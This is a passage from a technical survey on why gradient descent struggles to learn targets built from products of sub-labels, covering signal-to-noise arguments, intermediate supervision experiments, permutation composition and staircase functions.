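Up to logarithmic factors, SGD needs a number of examples proportional to $N$ when the exponent $k$ is 1 or 2, and to $N^{k-1}$ when $k$ is 3 or more. Once $m$ reaches any fixed positive level, a number of examples proportional to $N$ is enough to finish, for any $k$. When $k$ is 2 or more, the share of the data spent on this final descent therefore tends to zero as $N$ grows.

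Ben Arous and colleagues illustrated this with $N = 3{,}000$ and a target of exponent 3. When they ran SGD from random starts on 90 million examples, it needed nearly all of them to reach a noticeable correlation. When they started from a correlation of 0.5, SGD converged quickly in runs of 1.5 million examples.

Noise makes the plateau longer than the exact flow predicts. With exact gradients and a starting correlation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, the growth law would require about $N^{k/2}$ steps of a fixed size. With one random example per step, accumulated noise would overwhelm such a small correlation unless the steps were smaller, so more steps are needed. For $k = 10$, the requirement rises from $N^5$ to $N^9$. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) has a matching result for SGD without the rescaling. For exponents of 3 or more, its upper bound on the number of steps scales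 with the initial correlation $m_0$ as $m_0^{2(2-k)}$, the square of the factor $w_0^{2-k}$ in the plateau formula.

*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) describes the slow phase as an escape from a saddle at zero correlation, where the loss surface is level but not at a minimum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead attribute the failures they study to uninformative gradients, not saddle points. The two descriptions are compatible in the product model. The first $k-1$ derivatives of $-\rho^k$ vanish at $\rho = 0$, so for large $k$ the loss is almost flat in a wide region around the saddle, and in high dimensions nearly every random start lies in that region.

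These results concern one unknown direction, but Barzilai and Shamir prove a similar limit for products of $p$ smooth, bounded functions with mean zero, each of which depends on its own direction in a $d$-dimensional input. If those directions are perpendicular and $p$ is at least 2, standard SGD needs at least about $d^{p-1}$ steps. Their proof bounds the average gradient by a multiple of $m^{p-1}$, where $m$ measures the overlap between the directions the network depends on and the $p$ relevant ones. This factor matches the earlier $\rho^{k-1}$, but it applies to networks that may be deep and don't have the multiplication built in. The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, the correlation loss and a first layer much narrower than $d$, and it assumes that rare, very large gradients do not dominate.

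### A bound for any network

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already proved a bound on the gradient signal for an idealised picture task, as Theorem 3 of their paper. They replace the pictures with $k$ independent standard Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions. The sub-label of a vector $\mathbf{x}_l$ is the sign of $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{x}_l$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is an unknown vector of length 1, and the final label is again the product:

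$$h_{\mathbf{u}}(\mathbf{x}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{x}_k) = \prod_{l=1}^{k} \text{sign}(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{x}_l)$$

The candidates are the functions $h_{\mathbf{u}}$ for all possible $\mathbf{u}$. For any differentiable predictor, and for the same losses as in Theorem 1, the gradient variance over targets satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{H}, F, \mathbf{w}) \le (C\,r)^k\,G(\mathbf{w})^2, \qquad r = \sqrt{k \log(d)/d}$$

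where $C$ is a constant.

The proof begins with a single input and two candidate directions, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, at an angle $\theta$. Their signs differ on a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of inputs, so the correlation of the two signs is $1 - 2\theta/\pi$. This equals $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v})$, which is never larger in size than $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}$ itself. With $k$ independent inputs, the average factorises as before:

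$$\mathbb{E}\left[h_{\mathbf{u}}\,h_{\mathbf{v}}\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\text{sign}(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\text{sign}(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x})\right]\right)^k$$

The correlation of two product targets is therefore the $k$-th power of the correlation of their factors. If $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v} = 0.1$, for example, the signs have a correlation of 0.064, but the products of three signs have a correlation of only 0.00026.

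In $d$ dimensions, only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues choose $d^k$ directions whose pairwise inner products are at most a constant times $\sqrt{k \log(d)/d}$. The correlations of the corresponding targets are at most the $k$-th power of that bound.

Bessel's inequality needs exact orthogonality, so the proof replaces it with an approximate version. Take $n$ functions whose average square is 1 and whose pairwise correlations are at most $c$ in size. The average squared correlation of any function $g$ with them is then at most

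$$\mathbb{E}[g^2]\left(\frac{1}{n} + c\right)$$

With exact orthogonality, $c$ is zero and the bound is the same as before. Here $n = d^k$, so $1/n$ is negligible, and $c$ is the $k$-th power from the previous step. To extend the bound from the chosen directions to all possible ones, the proof applies a random rotation to the whole set. This preserves the inner products and makes each direction equally likely to point anywhere. The rest of the proof is the same as for Theorem 1.

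The table evaluates the bound, in units where $G = 1$, for 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in one picture. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, but a standard estimate for randomly chosen directions gives 2, so the last column is more realistic.

| $k$ | $\sqrt{k \log(d)/d}$ | Bound if the constant is 1 | Bound if the constant is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.017 | 0.068 |
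| 3 | 0.160 | 0.0041 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.184 | 0.0012 | 0.018 |

In both the theorem and its proof, the square root covers the whole fraction in the base of the power, but the paper's discussion after the theorem misstates the base as $k \log(d)/\sqrt{d}$. That base would be 0.71 for $k = 3$ and 0.95 for $k = 4$, so the bound would hardly shrink.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the theorem fully in line with their picture experiment, but at this size it is weak evidence. Any 784 perpendicular directions give 784 orthogonal targets, so Theorem 1 with the same random rotation limits the variance to 1/784, or about 0.0013, for every $k$, which is tighter than every entry in the last column. This limit also applies to $k = 1$, an ordinary linear classification problem that networks learn easily, so a bound of this size is not enough to predict failure. For larger problems, Theorem 3 gives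 a much tighter bound than counting perpendicular directions. With a million dimensions and $k = 10$, it gives about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ even with a constant of 2, compared with $10^{-6}$ from counting.

### A product of weights

A similar plateau appears when a network multiplies its own weights, even if the task has no sub-problems. Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Training Under Challenge*, study a chain of $K$ weights whose output is their product. The correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_K - 1)^2$.

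All weights start at the same value $\alpha$, which is at most 1/2. The derivative for each weight contains the product of all the others, $\alpha^{K-1}$. For $K \ge 3$, the time that gradient flow needs just to double the weights is at least

$$\frac{1 - 2^{2-K}}{K-2}\,\alpha^{2-K}$$

Ten weights that each start at 0.1 take about 12.5 million time units to double. The shared weight in the picture model doubles in a tenth of that time, because all ten pictures contribute to its gradient.

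Yeganegi and colleagues then add an intermediate target of 1 after every weight. Each weight now has its own loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_r - 1)^2$, which a single gradient step of size 1 reduces to zero. After $K$ such steps, one per weight, the total loss is zero. An ordinary gradient step on the whole chain computes the same number of derivatives, but with ten weights at 0.1 it lowers the loss from 0.5 by less than a hundred-millionth.

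The comparison isolates the mechanism, but it gives intermediate supervision an advantage because the targets reveal one particular solution. Many other sets of weights also multiply to 1, such as 2 and 1/2 followed by ones. Yeganegi and colleagues call this ladder of targets favourable and note that it uses the answer.

Training is also slow when the starting weights differ. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent on such a chain needs a number of steps exponential in its length under standard random starts. If the weights are random with mean 0 and variance 1, the product of many of them is usually tiny. Weights that start close to 1 can also get stuck when the correct output is negative. They shrink together, so their product collapses and progress nearly stops until one weight crosses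 zero. Shamir also trained chains of two to eight 25-by-25 matrices, and the results suggest that they can slow down exponentially too. He stresses that other starting values, adaptive step sizes or wider layers might avoid the problem.

Such repairs can work because a product in the parameters makes the gradient small but still informative. In the chain of ten equal weights, every derivative has the right sign, and the descent direction points straight at the solution. If each step has a fixed length regardless of the gradient's size, the weights move from 0.1 to 1 in less than three time units. Replacing the ten weights with a single weight removes the plateau, since the loss becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. The fading error signal in deep networks is the same kind of problem, which is why changes to the architecture can fix it.

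When the label is a product of $k$ sub-labels, averaging over examples shrinks the gradient by the same factor, $\rho^{k-1}$. With exact gradients, steps of fixed length would shorten the plateau here too, and ten pictures would take no longer than one. In practice, the learner has to estimate the gradient's direction from examples whose individual gradients almost cancel. The signal stands out from the noise only after about $1/\rho^{2(k-1)}$ examples. At $\rho = 0.1$, that is ten thousand examples for three pictures and $10^{18}$ for ten.

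## The line-image experiment and the noise in gradient estimates

In the product model, the network multiplies its scores correctly from the start. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tried the picture task on an ordinary network, which had to learn both to read the slopes and to combine them. For each picture, they drew a line at a random angle between 0 and 180 degrees, so upward and downward slopes were equally common. The line had a random length of 5 to 23 pixels, and its centre could be anywhere on the 28-by-28 grid.

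The first part of the network, which scored the pictures, was a small convolutional network similar to LeNet, an early design for recognising handwritten digits. It used the same weights for all $k$ pictures, and a sigmoid mapped its scores to between 0 and 1. The second part had one hidden layer of ReLU units, like the network in the parity experiment. It could therefore represent the product of the sub-labels, so the whole network could solve the task if the first part learned to detect the lines' slopes.

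Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judged both end-to-end training and intermediate supervision by accuracy on the final label for new pictures, which end-to-end training is designed to improve. End-to-end training nevertheless worked only for one and two pictures. With three or four, its accuracy was still at chance after 20,000 SGD iterations. Training with sub-labels reached a good solution within 2,500 iterations for every $k$ from 1 to 4.

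Sub-labels help the first part of the network, but the second part must still learn a parity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore expect training to succeed only when $k$ is small enough for SGD to learn that parity from perfect sub-labels.

### Measuring the signal and the noise

To find out why three pictures were too many, they compared the gradient's signal with its noise. The part of the gradient that depends on the label is, up to its sign, the average of $h(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{g}$ is again the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights. The signal is the squared length of this average, and the noise is the variance of single examples around it:

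$$\mathrm{Sig} = \left\| \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[h\,\mathbf{g}] \right\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{Noi} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}} \left\| h\,\mathbf{g} - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[h\,\mathbf{g}] \right\|^2$$

The signal-to-noise ratio is Sig divided by Noi. The target stays fixed here and only the examples vary, so the ratio can be estimated for the real task without a set of candidate targets. The ratio is closely related to the earlier bound for the idealised task, whose proof limits the average of Sig over all targets.

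Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated the ratio at random initial weights for the last layer of the first part, which produces the score for each picture. With sub-labels, the ratio stayed the same as $k$ grew. With the final label alone, it fell steeply, and they report that for three or more pictures it was below the precision of a 32-bit number, roughly $10^{-7}$.

The ratio determines how many examples a useful gradient estimate needs. Averaging over $n$ independent examples leaves the signal unchanged and divides the variance by $n$, so the squared length of the estimate is, on average,

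$$\mathbb{E}\left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x}_i) \right\|^2 = \mathrm{Sig} + \frac{\mathrm{Noi}}{n}$$

The signal outweighs the noise only when $n$ exceeds Noi/Sig, the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of $10^{-7}$, that takes ten million examples. SGD can spread them over many small steps, but processing them all in 20,000 iterations would require batches of 500.

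By the same formula, an estimate based on $n$ examples cannot detect a signal much smaller than Noi/$n$, so the lowest values in the plot show that the signal is tiny but not its exact size. These values also come from a single layer at the start of training. In the product model, the ratio improves as soon as the sub-predictor does.

That model roughly explains why the change between two and three pictures was so abrupt. If the initial correlation between the scores and the slopes is 1/28, each extra picture divides the ratio by $28^2 = 784$. Two pictures then need 784 times as many examples as one, three need about 615,000 times as many, and four need about 480 million times as many. A convolutional network may start with a different correlation, but any small value produces a similar jump. The experiment therefore shows that end-to-end training on three pictures is much slower, but it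 doesn't show that such training could never succeed.

Rounding can also hide a weak signal. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. When a computer adds up the gradients in a batch, it rounds each intermediate total, so a small contribution can be lost next to large terms that later cancel. Rounding also affects weight updates. Near 0.1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $7 \times 10^{-9}$ apart, so an update of less than half that size leaves the weight unchanged.

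Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that sampling noise and rounding together could mask the signal completely. For three pictures, sampling noise is probably the main cause of the masking. The ratio compares squared lengths, so a ratio of $10^{-7}$ means the signal is about 1/3,000 as long as the typical noise, a difference that 32-bit numbers can represent easily. With a starting correlation of 1/28, the signal would fall below the last binary digit of the noise only at around six pictures.

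### Less noise with the same signal

Sub-labels strengthen the signal in the picture task, but a second experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows that they can help even when they leave the average gradient unchanged. A network reads a news item $\mathbf{x}$ and divides an investment among $k$ stocks, such as those in the S&P 500. Each item is good news for exactly one stock, $y(\mathbf{x})$, which always gains. The other stocks each rise or fall independently with equal probability. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but it makes the noise easy to calculate.

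Write $z_i = \pm 1$ for the result of stock $i$ and $N_i(\mathbf{x})$ for the network's output for that stock. The loss is minus the total gain, $-\sum_i z_i N_i(\mathbf{x})$. If $G_i$ is the derivative of $N_i$ with respect to the weights, the end-to-end gradient from one example is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i\,G_i$$

A learner given the sub-label $y$ can use $-G_y$ as its gradient estimate instead of one computed from the results. Both estimates have the same average, because $z_y$ is always 1 and every other $z_i$ averages to zero.

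Their noise is very different. With three stocks, of which the first is the right one, the end-to-end estimate is $-(G_1 \pm G_2 \pm G_3)$ with random signs, while the estimate from the sub-label is always $-G_1$. When the end-to-end sum is squared and averaged over the random signs, all the mixed terms cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}\left\| \sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i\,G_i \right\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \|G_i\|^2, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\|G_y\|^2$$

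At random initial weights, the $G_i$ probably have similar lengths, so the end-to-end estimate has roughly $k$ times the variance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a result by Ghadimi and Lan that SGD needs on the order of $\bar{\nu}^2/\epsilon^2$ iterations to reach a point where the squared length of the gradient is at most $\epsilon$, where $\bar{\nu}^2$ is the largest variance along the way. By that estimate, end-to-end training with 500 stocks takes about 500 times as long.

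In the experiment, with inputs of 1,000 dimensions, end-to-end training was slower and ended with a higher loss. For large $k$, it could not close the gap in a reasonable time. This disadvantage is still far milder than in the picture task, because it grows in proportion to $k$ instead of exponentially. A batch $k$ times as large would make up for it.

### An earlier experiment with hints

*Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2013) had already described a composed task that networks failed to learn from final labels. The 2016 journal version gives the full results. Each input is a 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white image of three pentominoes, which are small shapes made of squares. The shapes come from ten classes, and each may be rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees or doubled in size. The final label is 1 if all three shapes belong to the same class and 0 otherwise.

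Their network also had two parts. The first processed each of the 64 blocks of the image separately and produced 11 numbers per block, one for each class and one for an empty block. The second combined these numbers into an answer. With hints, the first part learned to classify the shape in each block, and the second part then learned to predict the final label from the first part's output. Without hints, both parts learned together from the final label, and the 11 numbers had no assigned meaning.

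The table gives the percentage of errors on new images, where guessing gives 50.

| Training images | With hints | Same design, no hints | Standard convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7 | 48.6 | 49.8 |
| 40,000 | 3.1 | 36.0 | 49.8 |
| 80,000 | 0.01 | 12.4 | 49.8 |

After an extensive search for good settings, a larger version of the network reached 6.7 per cent error without hints on 80,000 images. Support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods all stayed near 50 per cent. Both halves of the task were easy separately. The first part of the network learned the shapes perfectly in one pass through 40,000 images, and a small network given the correct classes learned the final step without errors.

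Part of the gap comes from overfitting. The network without hints made no errors on its training images at any of the three sizes, so it had memorised them without learning the rule. But more data alone didn't remove the difficulty. When Gülçehre and Bengio trained on a stream of new images to rule out memorising, the error was still 27.5 per cent after about a million images. Another network without hints, and without a layer that standardised the middle outputs to mean 0 and variance 1, was at chance after 1.58 million.

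A brief period of hints had a lasting effect. After one pass with hints, the network's error rate on new images was still 39 per cent. Gülçehre and Bengio then continued training with only the final labels, and by the eighteenth pass the network made no errors. The same network did worse after 61 passes without hints.

They blamed "effective local minima", their term for any point where training stalls because the algorithm cannot find a way to lower the loss in a reasonable time. The term is broader than true local minima, where every small change to the weights raises the average loss or leaves it the same. By 2016, they cited research suggesting that true local minima were generally not the cause, and they left open whether the problem was poor conditioning. A loss is poorly conditioned when it is much steeper in some directions than in others, so steps small enough for the steep directions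 make little progress along the flat ones.

### Local minima or uninformative gradients

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note the similarity between the two experiments but blame uninformative and noisy gradients rather than local minima. The two explanations overlap, because a long plateau with a weak signal is also an effective local minimum. But true local minima would need different remedies, and several observations could distinguish them from a weak signal.

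Averaging the gradient over more examples can help show whether a stalled learner is at a local minimum or has a weak signal. At a local minimum, the average approaches zero, so a more accurate estimate doesn't help. If the signal is weak, the average is small but points in a consistent direction, and following it lowers the loss. When the problem begins also helps distinguish the two. In the picture task, the signal-to-noise ratio was already tiny at the initial weights, before training could have got stuck. This is good evidence for a weak signal, although it doesn't rule out a local minimum later on.

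Training from different random starts also helps show whether the obstacle is local minima or a weak signal. If local minima are the obstacle, some runs should avoid them and the rest should end at various losses, whereas nearly all runs should stall at chance performance if the signal is weak almost everywhere.

Success from a good starting point, by contrast, fits both explanations, local minima and a weak gradient signal. Gülçehre and Bengio took the effect of brief hints as evidence for local minima, and Nye and Saxe's parity network also had to start close to the solution. But a good start also helps in the product model, where the signal is weak.

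In a further experiment, Glasmachers placed his small pass-it-on modules on top of a digit classifier that was about 99.3 per cent accurate by itself. With two modules, only three runs out of ten learned to recognise all ten digits, and with four modules none learned anything. The weights stayed close to their initial values, so training had not led the network into a distant local minimum. Starting from well-trained image filters did not help. However, he stopped each run after 20 passes without improvement, which could have ended runs that were on a long plateau, and a fading error signal may again have contributed.

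Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, found strong evidence against true local minima in the pentomino task. They rebuilt the original network without hints and trained it for much longer. It began to make progress after more than 1,000 passes through the data.

They then solved the task completely by training an ordinary fully connected network, with 98.5 per cent fewer weights and no hints, on 486,000 images. With the original 80,000 images, this network reached an error of 1 per cent. It used only general-purpose improvements: batch normalisation, a newer activation function, a better scale for the initial weights, and the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight. None provides information about shapes. The final labels must therefore have produced a usable gradient all along, and poor conditioning seems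 a better explanation for the original failure than local minima or an absent signal.

The pentomino result does not contradict the line-image experiment, because the exponential bound applies to products of sub-labels, and the pentomino label is not one. Ramapuram and Webb also designed a harder task, All-Pairs, that is closer to parity. Each image contains several symbols, and its label is true if they can all be sorted into pairs of the same type, which requires an even number of each type.

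With eight symbols of up to four types, no standard network exceeded 92 per cent accuracy after 100 million examples. Ten runs of ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network, averaged 79 per cent. Two older and larger designs, VGG16 and VGG19, averaged within about one percentage point of chance, with almost no variation between runs. A weak signal would be expected to produce this pattern, although a fading error signal could also produce it. ResNet-18's accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so the random start or the order of the examples made a large difference.

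Again, each half of the task was easy on its own. A simple convolutional network learned to tell all 18 available symbols apart, and a fully connected one easily found the answer from the count of each type. Ramapuram and Webb therefore built a network, TypeNet, that compares each part of the image with a set of learned patterns and adds up the matches over the whole image. It reached 100 per cent in all ten runs without any sub-labels. TypeNet also solved the versions with ten and twelve symbols, but no network they tried fully solved the one with fourteen.

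## Which ways of combining sub-problems lose the signal

The pentomino and line-image tasks both combine a few easy sub-problems. An ordinary network solved the pentomino task from final labels alone, but end-to-end training stayed at chance on the line-image task with three images. One difference between the tasks is the rule that turns sub-labels into a final label. We can isolate its effect by taking $k$ independent sub-labels $y_1, \ldots, y_k$, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and changing only the rule $f$ that combines them. The correlation of $f$ with one sub-label, $y_1$, measures how much a learner that cannot yet solve any of the other sub-problems can infer about $y_1$ from the final label.

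### Product, "all true" and majority

Only examples where changing $y_1$ would change the final label affect the correlation. Among the rest, $y_1$ is +1 in half and −1 in the other half, so their contributions cancel.

- **Product.** Here $y_1$ always decides the final label, but the direction depends on the other sub-labels. If their product is +1, then $f = y_1$, and if it is −1, then $f = -y_1$. Both cases are equally common, so the correlation is 0 for every $k \ge 2$.
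- **All true.** The final label is +1 only if every sub-label is +1. The first sub-label decides only when all the others are +1, and then $f = y_1$. The correlation is therefore $2^{1-k}$.
- **Majority.** For odd $k$, the final label is the more common value. The first sub-label decides when the others tie, and again $f = y_1$. The correlation is the probability of a tie, $\binom{k-1}{(k-1)/2}/2^{k-1}$, or about $\sqrt{2/(\pi k)}$.

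| Number of sub-labels $k$ | Product | All true | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.27 |
| 21 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.18 |
| 101 | 0 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.08 |

Detecting a correlation of $c$ takes roughly $1/c^2$ examples. With nine sub-labels, that is about 13 examples for the majority rule and 65,000 for the all-true rule. Under the product rule, no number of examples reveals anything about $y_1$ on its own.

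The all-true signal is weak because positive examples are rare. With nine sub-labels, only one example in 512 has the final label +1. If a learner draws half its examples from the positives and half from the negatives, the correlation between $y_1$ and the final label rises to about 0.5. Balancing the examples doesn't strengthen the signal for the product, because $y_1$ is +1 in half of the examples with either final label.

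The rules also differ when the learner has made a little progress. Suppose again that the network combines its scores by the correct rule, and that the scores are +1 and −1 equally often and have correlation $\rho$ with the sub-labels. If $\hat{f}(S)$ is the Fourier coefficient of $f$ for a group $S$ of sub-labels, the correlation between the network's output and the final label is

$$\sum_S \hat{f}(S)^2\,\rho^{|S|}$$

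The product has a single term, with $|S| = k$, which gives $\rho^k$ as before. Majority has terms with $|S| = 1$, whose contribution to the gradient does not shrink as $\rho$ approaches zero. With nine sub-labels and $\rho = 0.1$, the ratio of the final label's gradient to the sub-labels' gradient is about 1/13 under majority, 1/30,000 under the all-true rule and 1/100,000,000 under the product.

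Composition therefore loses the signal when partial solutions are uncorrelated with the final label. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, use this condition to explain heuristically why parity and a task of their own are both hard. A partial solution can include the answers to several sub-problems. In the pentomino task, for example, knowing the class of one shape doesn't help predict whether all three match if all classes are equally common, but knowing that two shapes have different classes is enough to determine that the label is 0.

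Transformers show the same contrast between majority and parity. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on strings of bits. The transformers learned majority and computed it correctly on strings longer than those in training, but they could not fit even the training data for parity. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is probably optimisation rather than a limit on what the architecture can express.

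### Composing hidden and given permutations

Partial solutions can also be uncorrelated with the answer in tasks that do not multiply signs. Wang and colleagues start from a reasoning problem in which a model is given the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and must output the day John plays. The text links John to quarterback and football to Sunday, but the model must have already learned that a quarterback plays football.

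Their $k$-fold composition task alternates between links in the input and links that the learner has to discover. Each link is a permutation, a lookup table that sends the numbers 1 to $N$ to the same numbers in some order. The input consists of $k$ given permutations $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_k$ and a starting number $x$. The target also contains $k$ hidden permutations $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_k$, which stay the same for all examples:

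$$f_\pi(\sigma, x) = \sigma_k(\pi_k(\cdots \sigma_1(\pi_1(x)) \cdots))$$

Here is an example with $N = 3$ and $k = 2$.

| Order of use | Permutation | 1 becomes | 2 becomes | 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden, $\pi_1$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Given, $\sigma_1$ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Hidden, $\pi_2$ | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Given, $\sigma_2$ | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Starting from 1, the four lookups give 2, 1, 2 and 3, so the final label is 3. The learner sees $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$, the starting number and this label, but not the numbers in between.

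For any $k$ that is a power of two, Wang and colleagues construct a transformer that solves the task exactly with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers, instead of one layer per lookup. The first layer stores the hidden permutations and joins each one to the given permutation that follows it. Each later layer joins the resulting chains two at a time, doubling their length, so five layers are enough for 16 pairs of permutations.

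Learning the hidden permutations from final labels is much harder. Let a second candidate target have hidden permutations $\rho_1, \ldots, \rho_k$, and let $m_i$ be the number of entries on which $\pi_i$ and $\rho_i$ agree. For random inputs, Wang and colleagues calculate how often the two targets give the same answer, beyond the $1/N$ expected by chance:

$$\Pr[f_\pi = f_\rho] - \frac{1}{N} = \frac{N-1}{N} \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{m_i - 1}{N-1}$$

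This excess plays the role of the correlation, and it is again a product with one factor per sub-problem. For $N = 3$, each factor is 1 if the two permutations are the same, 0 if they agree on one entry and −1/2 if they agree on none. Suppose a learner has found $\pi_2$ in the example, but its version of $\pi_1$ leaves every number unchanged. That version is right only for the number 3, so $m_1 = 1$, the product is zero, and the learner does no better than chance even though it has $\pi_2$ exactly right.

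Two random permutations agree on one entry on average, so for a random guess each factor averages zero and has a typical size of $1/(N-1)$. The product has a typical size of about $(N-1)^{-k}$. For $N = 5$ and $k = 16$, two random targets typically have a correlation of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. The correlation becomes useful only when the guesses for all the permutations are much better than random, just as $\rho^k$ becomes large only when $\rho$ is close to 1.

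Wang and colleagues use this formula to prove a lower bound for statistical query learners that see only $k$-fold examples. To get its error below a constant, such a learner must make at least $N^{\Omega(k)}$ queries or use a tolerance of at most $N^{-\Omega(k)}$, where $\Omega(k)$ grows at least in proportion to $k$.

The proof uses a large set of nearly uncorrelated targets, each corresponding to a list of $k$ permutations. The permutations come from a collection in which no two agree on more than $r$ entries, and a simple counting argument gives at least $r!$ of them. The lists are chosen so that any two differ in at least half of their positions. This leaves at least $(r!/4)^{k/2}$ lists, and the correlation between any two of the corresponding targets is at most $(2r/N)^{k/2}$.

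The rest of the argument is the same as for parities, except that the targets are only nearly orthogonal. If $c$ is the largest correlation between any two targets, one query with tolerance $\tau$ can rule out at most $2/(\tau^2 - c)$ of them. With $r$ around $\log N$, the learner must either make very many queries or use a tolerance small enough to detect correlations of size $c$.

As with parity, the theorem allows the worst possible errors, and Wang and colleagues call its connection to gradient descent heuristic. But their experiment is consistent with the theorem. A standard transformer failed to learn the 4-fold task from 4-fold examples alone but succeeded when they mixed in shorter compositions.

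The hidden permutations are essential to the lower bound, because without them there would be only one target. In a related task, $k$-hop induction, the learner follows a chain of $k$ links that are all in the input. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that solved this task even on inputs longer than those in training. In earlier experiments cited by Wang and colleagues, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky found the task difficult to learn without easier examples. The number of links is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless we also know which links the learner must discover.

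### Staircase functions

Emmanuel Abbe and several co-authors have proposed two ways to predict from the target itself whether gradient training will succeed. One applies to functions of a few unknown bits among $d$ random bits. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two such functions:

$$h_1 = z_1 z_2 z_3, \qquad h_2 = z_1 + z_1 z_2 + z_1 z_2 z_3$$

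Both functions depend on the same three bits and contain the parity $z_1 z_2 z_3$, but $h_2$ also has lower-degree terms that lead up to the parity like the steps of a staircase. The label of $h_2$ is a number such as 3 or −1, so these terms provide partial credit within the final label.

A hidden unit learns the bits of $h_2$ one at a time. The gradient for its weight on $z_2$ contains the average of the product of the label, the slope of the unit's activation function and $z_2$. This average is zero if the unit does not yet depend on $z_1$ or $z_2$. The label's $z_1$ term does produce a gradient for the weight on $z_1$, so the unit learns that bit first. Its slope then varies with $z_1$, and the average now includes $z_1z_2 \cdot z_1 \cdot z_2 = 1$, so the $z_1z_2$ term produces a gradient for the weight on $z_2$. Once the unit depends on both bits, the third term produces a gradient for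 the weight on $z_3$ in the same way. For $h_1$, no weight receives a useful signal until the unit already depends on the other two bits.

A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The function $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ has the property, but $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3$ does not, because its second term adds two bits at once. Abbe and colleagues prove that the property is necessary for very wide two-layer networks to learn a fixed function by SGD from a number of examples proportional to $d$. They also prove that it is nearly sufficient, since it guarantees success for all coefficients except a set of measure zero, which randomly chosen coefficients would almost never fall in. The exceptions include some symmetric functions, for which training cannot separate certain bits.

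Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, also consider functions whose terms add several new bits at once. They define the leap of a function as the largest number of new bits that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. Both $h_2$ and the longer staircase with four single bits have leap 1, while a parity of $k$ bits has leap $k$. They conjecture that SGD with fresh examples needs about $d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps to learn a function with leap $L$, up to logarithmic factors and with rare exceptions. Under this conjecture, a parity of eight bits takes about $d^7$ steps, but adding the parity of the first four bits to the label reduces that to about $d^3$.

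They prove a version of the conjecture only for a representative class of functions of Gaussian inputs. The proof also requires a two-layer network, separate training of the two layers and a modified SGD step. An experiment with ordinary SGD gives the conjecture some support on random bits. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on 100 bits, with the target

$$z_1 + z_1 \cdots z_5 + z_1 \cdots z_9 + z_1 \cdots z_{14}$$

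The test error fell in stages separated by long plateaus. The network learned the first term in roughly $d$ steps, each of the next two in about $d^3$, and the last, which adds five bits, in about $d^4$.

The leap distinguishes the product from majority and the all-true rule, which both have leap 1 because they contain a term for each individual bit. But the leap does not reflect the size of the coefficients. For nine bits, each single-bit term has a coefficient of 0.27 under majority and only 0.004 under the all-true rule. When $k$ is fixed and $d$ grows, this difference is only a constant factor.

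*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) instead uses the number of terms and the number of bits in each to bound a transformer's error on new inputs. The bound assumes the transformer has already fitted its training data with a suitably flat solution, so it does not address whether following the gradient leads to such a solution.

### Globality degree

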